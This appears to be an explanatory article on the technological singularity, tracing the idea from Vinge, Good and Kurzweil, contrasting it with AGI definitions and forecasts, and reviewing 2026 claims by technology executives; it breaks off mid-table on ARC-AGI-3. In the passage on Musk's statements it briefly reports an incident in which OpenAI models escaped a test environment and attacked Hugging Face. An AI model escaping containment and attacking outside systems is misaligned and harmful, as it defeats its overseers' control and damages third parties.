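# The technological singularity: machine intelligence beyond human understanding, and how it differs from AGI

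## What is the technological singularity, and where did the idea come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point beyond which machine intelligence shapes events in ways that humans cannot understand or foresee. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the term that meaning in the 1980s. Other writers have since used it for fast technological change in general, or for the merging of people with machines, so people who argue about the singularity often mean different things by it.

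Discussions of the singularity often use three related terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ in breadth and threshold. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in machine intelligence, which would happen if AI systems built better AI systems, which built better ones in turn. AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, and an intelligence explosion is one process that might lead from the first to the second. The singularity in Vinge's sense instead concerns whether people can still understand what is happening.

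### Two borrowed images

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a usable answer. A simple example is 1/x. When x is 0.1 the value is 10, when x is 0.001 it is 1,000, and it keeps growing as x approaches zero. At x = 0 there is no value, because no number multiplied by zero gives 1. The formula works for every other value of x, but finding out what happens at zero requires another method.

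A well-known example in physics is the singularity at the centre of a black hole. The entry *Singularity* in the SF Encyclopedia explains that theoretical models assume gravity must squeeze all of a black hole's mass into an infinitesimal volume, and that the calculated gravitational attraction close to that volume approaches infinity. A black hole also has an event horizon, the boundary from behind which not even light can escape. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, distinguished the singularity from the event horizon and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that at the singularity the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future would break down."

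A black hole's horizon conceals what is inside only from people outside it, because no signal gets back out. Davide Castelvecchi, answering a reader's letter in Science News, pointed out that someone falling into a black hole does cross the horizon and experience what is inside.

The mathematical meaning of "singularity" fits a curve of technological progress that runs to infinity at a finite date, since the curve is useless as a forecast from that date on. A quantity that grows like 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a fixed future date, runs to infinity as t approaches T. Exponential growth, which popular accounts of the singularity often invoke, has no singularity in this sense, because a quantity that doubles every two years, for example, is finite at every future date.

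The event horizon fits the claim about understanding because events beyond it continue, perhaps in an orderly way, but outside observers cannot see them. Vinge used both this image and that of a formula that fails at zero, without separating them. In a 1983 magazine piece, quoted in part in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he compared the coming change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The center is the singularity, not the horizon, but he chose it for being "impenetrable", as a horizon is to an outsider. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) describes a point where "our models must be discarded", which is closer to the image of the formula.

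### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" first appears in connection with technology in an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

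Later writers have relied heavily on this one sentence, which comes from a paragraph about a different subject, von Neumann's worry that civilisation might come to value abstract science less. Ulam did not record which of the two men used the word "singularity", and the passage does not mention thinking machines. Nothing in the obituary suggests that "essential singularity" was meant in its technical mathematical sense, a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. When Vinge quoted the sentence in 1993, he treated it as a paraphrase of von Neumann's own words, which goes slightly further than Ulam did. He also judged that von Neumann was thinking of normal progress rather than superhuman minds, and he seems to have been right about that.

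The idea that machines would overtake people has separate origins. In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in 1959 and named it an "intelligence explosion" in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the explosion would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

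Irving John Good supplied the mechanism for the technological singularity, though several accounts, including History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, credit him with the whole idea. He wrote of an explosion, not a singularity, and concluded that the machines would leave human intelligence "far behind". This is a claim about relative ability, so people could be far behind a machine and still understand its explanations. Good counted on this when he hoped the machine would be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", since its advice would help only if people could follow it.

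Vinge added the claim about understanding. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 *Strange Horizons* interview that he had first used the term this way in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists the 1983 piece, published in the January issue of *Omni*, as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity." In the *Omni* piece, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding."

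Vinge came to this idea partly through a problem he had writing science fiction. He liked realistic stories, and he also liked galactic empires. As he explained to Blaschke, such empires now seemed likely to come only after superhuman minds, and neither he nor his readers could follow what those minds would do. One workaround was a disaster that knocks technology back to a level he could describe. Another, in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, was a galaxy divided into zones that limit how far progress can go.

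Vinge's stories from 1984 to 1986 do not show the event itself. A few people, sealed away from time in devices called bobbles, emerge to find the Earth empty. They work out that innovations had been arriving within months of each other, then within days, and that the record then stops. Brand quotes the characters, who call this the Singularity, "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", and add that the new models are beyond human intelligence. The second point matters more. Physicists in the early twentieth century also had to replace their models, but they could learn the new ones and teach them to students, whereas Vinge was describing a change after which humans could not do that.

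His view on this changed little. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University keeps in a collection of predictions, he said he chose the name because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point." In 2003 he still called the world afterwards "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity."

### The 1993 essay and its forecast

Vinge presented the essay that made the idea famous at a symposium which NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. He listed four routes to an intelligence greater than human:

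- engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- the links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Only the first of these is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. Vinge spent much of the essay on the others, which he called intelligence amplification, and suggested projects such as allowing human-computer teams in chess tournaments. He thought amplification was very likely the easier route, because in human beings the hardest development problems have "already been solved."

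All four routes lead to superhuman intelligence, which Vinge treated as the defining feature of the Singularity; very fast progress alone would not qualify. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

Vinge's essay opens by forecasting that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In the body of the essay, he wrote that he expected the creation itself, not just the means, within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ran out in March 2023 without the superhuman intelligence he had described. The window from 2005 to 2030 has about four years left.

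Vinge based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he acknowledged that the comparison with the brain was shaky. He reported that most participants at an August 1992 workshop thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case computers might be short by a factor of ten billion. If that minority was right, Vinge conceded, "we might never see a Singularity". Instead, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s, very powerful machines would never wake up, and people would see a golden age that was also the end of progress. He returned to this possibility in a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity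 Does NOT Happen?"

The missed date is evidence against his forecasting method, but it has little bearing on whether humans could understand a superhuman mind, because hardware trends don't settle that question.

### Kurzweil changes the meaning

The meaning of "singularity" had begun to change before the word reached a wide audience. Brand reported in 1999 that many people, including the computer designer Danny Hillis, were using it as shorthand for an impending acceleration and convergence of technologies. Some enthusiasts had agreed that what they called the "techno-rapture" would come around 2035.

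In 2005 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, which popularized the word and established its newer meaning for many readers. Kurzweil based his argument on long-term trends of accelerating change, and he expected humans to merge with their machines. The archived encyclopaedia article *Technological singularity* quotes him as predicting "no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine". He placed the singularity in 2045, when he expected computer-based intelligence to significantly exceed the sum of all human brainpower. He did not count earlier advances because they would not yet bring "a profound expansion of our intelligence."

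The "our" in that phrase matters because Kurzweil's people go through the horizon, like the traveller in Castelvecchi's letter, and find out what is there, while Vinge's observers stand outside and cannot see in. If everyone merged with the machines, there might be nobody left who found the new world incomprehensible. Vinge had allowed for this, since his last two routes work by raising human intelligence, but he also expected that some people would remain unaltered. Brand had pictured the same split in harsher terms, as a society that fragments until only those near the leading edge of technology can comprehend the world. The incomprehensibility claim is that machine intelligence will come to develop in ways humans cannot understand. Merger would limit that claim to humans who stay as they are, the ones Vinge had in mind.

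Current usage mixes these ideas. The definition in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction begins with "the point at which technological innovation radically transforms society", narrows to the point at which AGI outpaces human intelligence, and ends with a transition to posthumanity. It does not mention understanding, although the first quotation under it is Vinge's 1983 sentence about a world beyond our understanding.

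### Three schools

In September 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI writer and advocate of the intelligence-explosion view, tried to sort out the confusion in an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He divided singularity discussion into three schools and described a modest core claim and a stronger version for each.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
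| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Only an equally smart mind could know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
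| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than human can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent to superintelligence is rapid | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky called the schools "logically distinct". He thought that their three core claims support each other but that their strong claims tend to contradict each other. His example was a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast conflicts with the explosion school, which expects progress to have outpaced Moore's law by then, and with the strong event-horizon claim that nobody can make such a forecast at all.

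Each of the three claims could be true while the other two are false. Suppose technology keeps accelerating for another century, in energy, medicine and computing alike, but no machine or enhanced person ever becomes smarter than the smartest humans, and engineers understand each new device. Then only the claim of accelerating change is true. Or suppose progress slows, and after many decades a laboratory builds one mind far beyond any human's, which cannot improve itself or design a successor. If people cannot understand its reasons or aims, they face an event horizon without accelerating change or an intelligence explosion. Finally, suppose technology has been advancing at a steady pace when a machine appears that can redesign itself, and within a year it goes through many generations. If each generation comes with an explanation that human engineers can follow and check, and they can see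 where the process is heading, this is an intelligence explosion with no event horizon and no long acceleration before it.

The event-horizon and explosion schools are not entirely separate, because both require a mind smarter than a human's. Evidence that nobody can build one would therefore count against both. But if such a mind can be built, how fast it improves and whether people can understand it are still separate questions, and rapid improvement is not evidence that people can't understand it.

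Vinge's own essay covers more than the one category Yudkowsky gave it. It starts from the acceleration of progress, borrows Good's runaway, and then concludes that our old models must be discarded. Still, Yudkowsky was right that the event-horizon thesis is the original meaning of the term as Vinge used it, and that thesis is absent from both Good's work and Kurzweil's curves. From here on, "the singularity" without further qualification means the event-horizon sense.

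## How does the singularity differ from AGI?

AGI does not necessarily lead to the singularity in Vinge's sense, or the singularity to AGI. People could still understand the work of a machine that matched them at almost everything, and a machine that can do only one thing may already do it in a way nobody can follow. Researchers also disagree about how much a machine must be able to do to count as AGI, which complicates the comparison.

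### What would count as AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. Gubrud's definition conveys the ambition but provides no test for whether a system qualifies.

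The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system would have to work largely on its own and do better than people, not just equal them. The definition does not specify whether physical work counts, or whether "most" refers to occupations, tasks or wages, so a purely digital system might pass on one reading and fail on another. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the even vaguer wording "generally smarter than humans". According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 give AGI less weight than the charter did.

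In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid called "Levels of AGI". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that they analysed nine earlier definitions and case studies, then proposed rating each system on performance and breadth. Performance runs from Level 0, which is no AI, to Level 5, where a system outperforms every human. A "Competent" system performs at about the human median, and a "Virtuoso" system reaches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Breadth is either narrow or general, and a general system must also be able to learn new skills. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid, which lists the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as narrow Virtuoso systems and marks Virtuoso AGI as "not yet achieved". Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason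 Gabriel objected in 2025 that generality is also a matter of degree, and proposed five levels for it.

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, followed this up in March 2026 with a plan for measurement. They list ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and work out what percentage of those people each system beats on each faculty. So far they have drawn such profiles only for imaginary systems, because they think existing tests leave large gaps in areas such as attention, learning and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). They also chose to measure what a system accomplishes and ignore how. That is sensible for a test of ability, but it means a system could outperform 99% of people on all ten faculties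 without anyone knowing how it works.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to put a number on AGI. It defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental skills and its proficiency at them. The paper tests ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. The paper divides these abilities into narrower skills with sample tasks. One reasoning task is to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each guess. For long-term memory storage, a user might ask the system to summarise the end of a novel draft that they discussed the day before.

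On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but their scores varied widely between abilities. GPT-5 scored the full 10% each for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7% for reasoning (where GPT-4 had scored zero) and only 4% for visual processing. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could reach 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the score for each ability. They also acknowledge that equal weighting is only one reasonable choice and that their examples are specific to English.

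Hendrycks and colleagues have published no scores for newer models. In August 2026 their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and later work such as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses the original table. The 57% is a 2025 model's score, so quoting it as a measure of how far AI is from AGI today would be a mistake.

A machine could meet one of these definitions but not the other. A well-educated adult is not better at surgery than surgeons or at tax law than tax lawyers, so a machine could score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and still fail OpenAI's because specialists outperform it in most jobs. Developers already make up for a model's missing long-term memory by feeding it very long texts, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". If such workarounds satisfied employers, a machine might conversely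 outperform people at most paid work while still scoring zero on long-term memory. OpenAI also requires a high degree of independence, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave open whether good performance in response to prompts is enough, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out.

### Performance and comprehension

None of these definitions mentions whether people can understand the system. Hendrycks and colleagues also define six related kinds of AI, including superintelligence and "recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research without human input. They note that some of these could arrive before AGI and others after it. All six are also defined by what the system can do.

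| | AGI | The singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | A level of ability that a system has | A change in the human position, after which people cannot follow events |
| Yardstick | Human performance | Human comprehension |
| How to test for it | Give people and the system the same tasks and compare the results | Check whether informed people can explain what machines are doing and foresee what comes next; there is no standard test |
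| Does it come by degrees? | Yes, although most definitions set a pass mark somewhere | Vinge pictured a boundary, but understanding could fail in one field at a time, and for laypeople before experts |

An examiner can test for AGI by giving one machine a set of tasks. Testing for the singularity would also require examining how well people understand the machine and how much of the world depends on it. The same machine might be baffling when few researchers have studied it and well understood ten years later, even if its abilities haven't changed.

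### Four combinations

Suppose a company's back office runs on an AI system that matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. It drafts contracts, remembers last year's disputes and learns new software when the company switches. When an auditor asks why it held back a payment, it gives a reason, and the auditor confirms it from the records. This AGI might put a great many people out of work, but there would be no singularity, because people would understand what had happened.

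However, AGI will probably not be as evenly matched to humans as this example suggests. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks, and adds that the first such system will already be superhuman on many of them, because current models are. GPT-5, for example, had full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, so by the time a successor catches up on memory, it may be doing mathematics that its examiners can't follow. The threshold for AGI sets a minimum for a system's abilities but no maximum, so calling a system "human-level" doesn't guarantee that humans will understand what it does.

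AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a narrow system that is superhuman and, in an important respect, opaque. Biologists can compare a predicted shape with one measured in the laboratory, but the program does not explain step by step how the protein's sequence leads to that shape. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo are the other standard example of such systems. *From AGI to ASI* does not count AlphaFold or AlphaGo as superintelligence because each excels in a single domain. AlphaFold has not brought about a singularity either, since people can still understand what it is for and what they are doing with its results.

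Narrow systems could conceivably do more than that in combination. Separate programs might set prices, route freight, balance the power grid and trade shares, each reacting to the others and working in a way its owners cannot explain. The course of the economy might then depend on decisions that nobody could explain, even though none of the programs could hold a conversation or learn a new job. This would meet the definition of the singularity without any AGI, although it would lack the single superhuman mind that Vinge envisioned.

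Vinge's scenario combines AGI and the singularity. In it, a machine that far surpasses every human in every field directs research and industry. People see new medicines and factories appear, but they can't work out the reasons behind them or what the machine is aiming for.

A machine can be better than people at a task without being hard to understand. A car's route planner, for example, compares far more roads in a second than a driver could in a week, but its method is in textbooks and a person could check any step by hand. It is neither AGI, because it does only one task, nor an example of the singularity, because people can understand it.

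Neither concept implies the other by definition. An argument from AGI to the singularity needs at least three further premises: that AGI leads to machines well beyond human level, that people cannot understand such machines, and that the machines come to direct events instead of only answering questions. If any of these is false, AGI could arrive without a singularity. An argument from the singularity to AGI needs only one further premise, that no collection of narrow systems could have such wide effects. That is plausible, though the example of the economy shows it is not certain. A singularity would be fairly strong evidence that someone had built AGI or something beyond it, while the arrival of AGI would be much weaker evidence of a singularity.

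Some researchers define AGI in a way that brings it closer to the singularity. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) requires sustained, autonomous self-improvement for the level it labels "AGI". Such a system would have the mechanism of an intelligence explosion from the start, but it would still be unclear whether people could understand the results.

### How long might the gap be?

Kurzweil predicts AGI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He told Science Friday that in 1999 he had predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and reach AGI, "where basically a computer can do anything a human can do." His 2024 book sets a higher bar for AGI than that remark suggests. According to a discussion of the book on JD Supra, he would accept a machine as AGI only once it matched the top experts in every field.

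Kurzweil's 2045 is his date for merging people with machines, so the sixteen years between his dates are not the interval between AGI and the singularity in Vinge's sense. According to the publisher's summary of his book *The Singularity is Nearer*, AI will pass human level by the end of this decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s, well before the merger. If superintelligent machines are beyond human understanding, Vinge's event would fall in the 2030s on Kurzweil's timetable, and people would begin to catch up in 2045. A Nautilus piece on the book reports that he now places the merger less exactly, "some time in the 2040s".

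Many AI researchers expect a shorter route from AGI to the singularity, because a machine with human-level skills could work on AI research itself. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers presented a formal argument for the step from human-level AI to greater-than-human AI. In the interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), all but two participants were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it were the natural consequence of automating AI research, though they disagreed widely about when and how fast it would happen. Participants also used "singularity", "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" in much the same way. Using the words like this makes it hard to express the idea that machines might improve very quickly and remain understandable.

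Surveys suggest more doubt about speed. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median researcher gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts put the chance at 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, put it at 8%. For scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters raised the figure to 18%.

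Progress might also stall near the human level. The blogger Scott Alexander lists several possible reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, although he expects AGI fairly soon. Progress might be harder at the top of the human range than at the bottom, because models have fewer examples of top-level work to learn from. Systems might not learn continuously from experience, or a shortage of computing power around 2028 might slow progress. He calls self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, since it "could fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical". If it fizzled, the world could have AGI for decades without a singularity.

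Other researchers doubt that AGI is a single threshold. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is a collection of specialised skills, which evolution shaped for particular needs, and that there is no reason to expect the most capable machines to have the same ones. It proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important new tasks, including tasks that humans can't do. If this is right, nobody will be able to identify the day AGI arrived. A singularity would still be possible, because highly specialised machines can be opaque too.

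*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against a sudden arrival. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the AI success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The improvement was broad and steady, with little sign of abrupt jumps in particular kinds of work. However, the study covers only text tasks suited to language models. Humans also still did most AI research during this period, so the study can't show whether progress would stay gradual after machines took over that work.

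### What the forecasts are about

People discussing the singularity often cite forecasters, but the main current surveys estimate when some version of human-level AI or better will arrive. The latest AI Impacts survey was published in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. It drew on 1,580 researchers who had published in six leading venues, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's answers from April and May 2026. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, collects predictions continuously. Its dates below come from its list of AGI questions in July 2026.

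| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Every occupation becomes fully automatable | 50% chance by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panellists agree that an AI system on sale beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
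| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| Alexander | AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% chance by 2034 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

The two AI Impacts dates are 56 years apart, although the milestones sound almost the same. AI Impacts defines the second as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would be left over. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the answers differ so much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the gap in the 2023 round at more than 69 years. That review describes high-level machine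 intelligence as the ability to do most professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a far lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply, so even specialists in these forecasts seem to lose track of what a date refers to at times.

AI Impacts also got replies from only about 10% of the researchers it contacted, and thinks people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less in the venues the survey used. The answers were also more than 18 months old when the survey appeared. The median date for high-level machine intelligence has moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one, so a new round might well give an even earlier date.

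The Forecasting Research Institute set an unusually demanding standard for AGI. The system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and it can cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The median forecast of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, half of 80%, so quoting the year alone overstates the forecast's certainty.

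Researchers distinguish between AGI and superintelligence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, while only 5.9% thought superintelligence did. The poll was small, but 26.2% believed that AI could already improve itself recursively, slightly more than believed AGI existed, so some respondents evidently think self-improvement can come before AGI.

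A separate Metaculus question covers the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence, but superintelligence, like AGI, is a level of ability. Forecasting the singularity in Vinge's sense would require a question about what people can understand, such as the year by which most specialists in a field will be unable to explain its main new results, even with the machines' help.

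## What did people mean in 2026 when they said AGI or the singularity had arrived?

In 2026 the heads of several technology companies announced that AGI or the singularity had arrived. Some meant that AI now matched people at most mental work. Others meant that it was improving very fast or had begun to help build its successors. Hardly anyone meant what Vinge had meant by the singularity, that people could no longer understand what machines were doing.

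*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) and *AI singularity explained* (Shivam) collect many of the announcements. The table lists these and a few others in order, with the claim closest to each.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Closest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | Fast progress and early self-improvement |
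| January 2026 | Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX | "we have entered the singularity" | Unclear |
| March 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AGI in effect already exists (paraphrase) | Human-level ability |
| May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "in the foothills of the singularity" | Fast progress towards it |
| 22 July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | Unclear |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Fast progress |
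| August 2026 | Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | "the world had entered the singularity" | Fast economic change |
| September 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | "we are now in the AGI era" | Human-level ability |
| September 2026 | Huang | "AGI has arrived" | Human-level ability |
| October 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | The singularity began this year (paraphrase) | Science moving faster than people can keep up with |
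| 22 November 2026 | Musk | "Welcome to the Singularity" | Superhuman ability |
| 22 November 2026 | Alexandr Wang, Meta | "Superintelligence is arriving" | Superhuman ability, soon |

### Fast progress under an old name

Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his personal blog, opened with the image of an event horizon, then wrote that the situation was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be." He seems to have meant a point of no return, not a limit on what people can foresee, since he calmly described what would come next. Wonders would become routine, he wrote, and then "table stakes", the minimum people expect.

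Altman's evidence was that scientists reported being two or three times more productive than before AI. He also pointed out that AI could speed up AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He conceded that this is different from a system updating its own code with no human involved. Fortune (2025) left out that concession when it described his event horizon as the point "at which AI begins to improve itself."

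Musk's statements are harder to interpret. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus traces similar remarks by Musk back to 2017, so the ones from 2026 may not refer to anything that happened that year. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Musk's July post was a reply to a post about recent AI advances, including an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Shivam writes that Musk endorsed Altman's framing, but Musk posted three days before Altman's podcast interview came out.

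Hassabis made a more limited claim, because being in the foothills means not having arrived yet. Shivam reports that he spoke after Google's developer conference on 20 May and compared the progress of AI agents to a dress rehearsal. Marcus, who rejects the other announcements, calls this version "safer".

Altman's remark in July received the most attention. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described the singularity as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, with progress that may be difficult to control. Altman gave no such definition, and no evidence, in the remarks ABC News quotes. He said that he and his colleagues were now in the moment they used to talk about over lunch "in a very not-serious way", and that he had been waiting for it all his life.

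Kurzweil expected an unmistakable break, whereas the transformation Altman describes begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that each new ability can then count as another sign that the singularity is under way, and it is hard to say what would count against it.

The Collison brothers, who founded the payments company Stripe, did offer figures. In a letter to investors they dated the singularity to 1 January 2026, although they admitted the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Stripe told Kahn that since January new sign-ups had risen 50% on the year before, its biggest jump ever, and that incorporations through its Atlas service had more than doubled. The median new customer of 2026 was earning 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. Using US Census data, the Nasdaq Economic Institute found that the number of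 one-person firms had grown 20% since 2025, which it attributed to AI agents doing work that founders would once have hired someone to do.

If those figures are correct, they are decent evidence of accelerating change, the first of Yudkowsky's three schools. They have no bearing on Vinge's claim, because Stripe can measure the change month by month and outside economists have a plausible, ordinary explanation for it.

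Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Import AI 458* in May that people might soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor. By October he was telling the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. According to Kahn, he quoted Vinge as defining the singularity as the moment when AI accelerates science to a pace that humans will struggle to keep up with. That definition leaves out the superhuman minds that Vinge considered essential.

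The phrase "keep up" makes a claim about speed sound like one about understanding. A doctor can fall behind on medical journals even though she would understand every article if she had time to read it. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, and Kahn reports that some mathematicians expected to need months or even years to work through and understand the proofs. This is closer to Vinge's subject than anything Stripe measured, but those mathematicians still expected to understand the proofs with enough time.

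### The "AGI era" and ARC-AGI-3

Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at a press briefing in early September that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The briefing was about the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. He thought people looking back in a couple of years might date AGI to about that time, and perhaps to Astra. He stressed the model's skill at operating a computer and its score on a test called ARC-AGI-3.

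Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips and is a major partner of OpenAI, then declared that AGI had arrived with Astra. He had said in March that it more or less existed already. But Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term" and very poorly defined, while OpenAI's president was announcing the AGI era.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which built it, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that humans can solve all of them. AI models did very badly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

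Astra's score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and manages what information carries over between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
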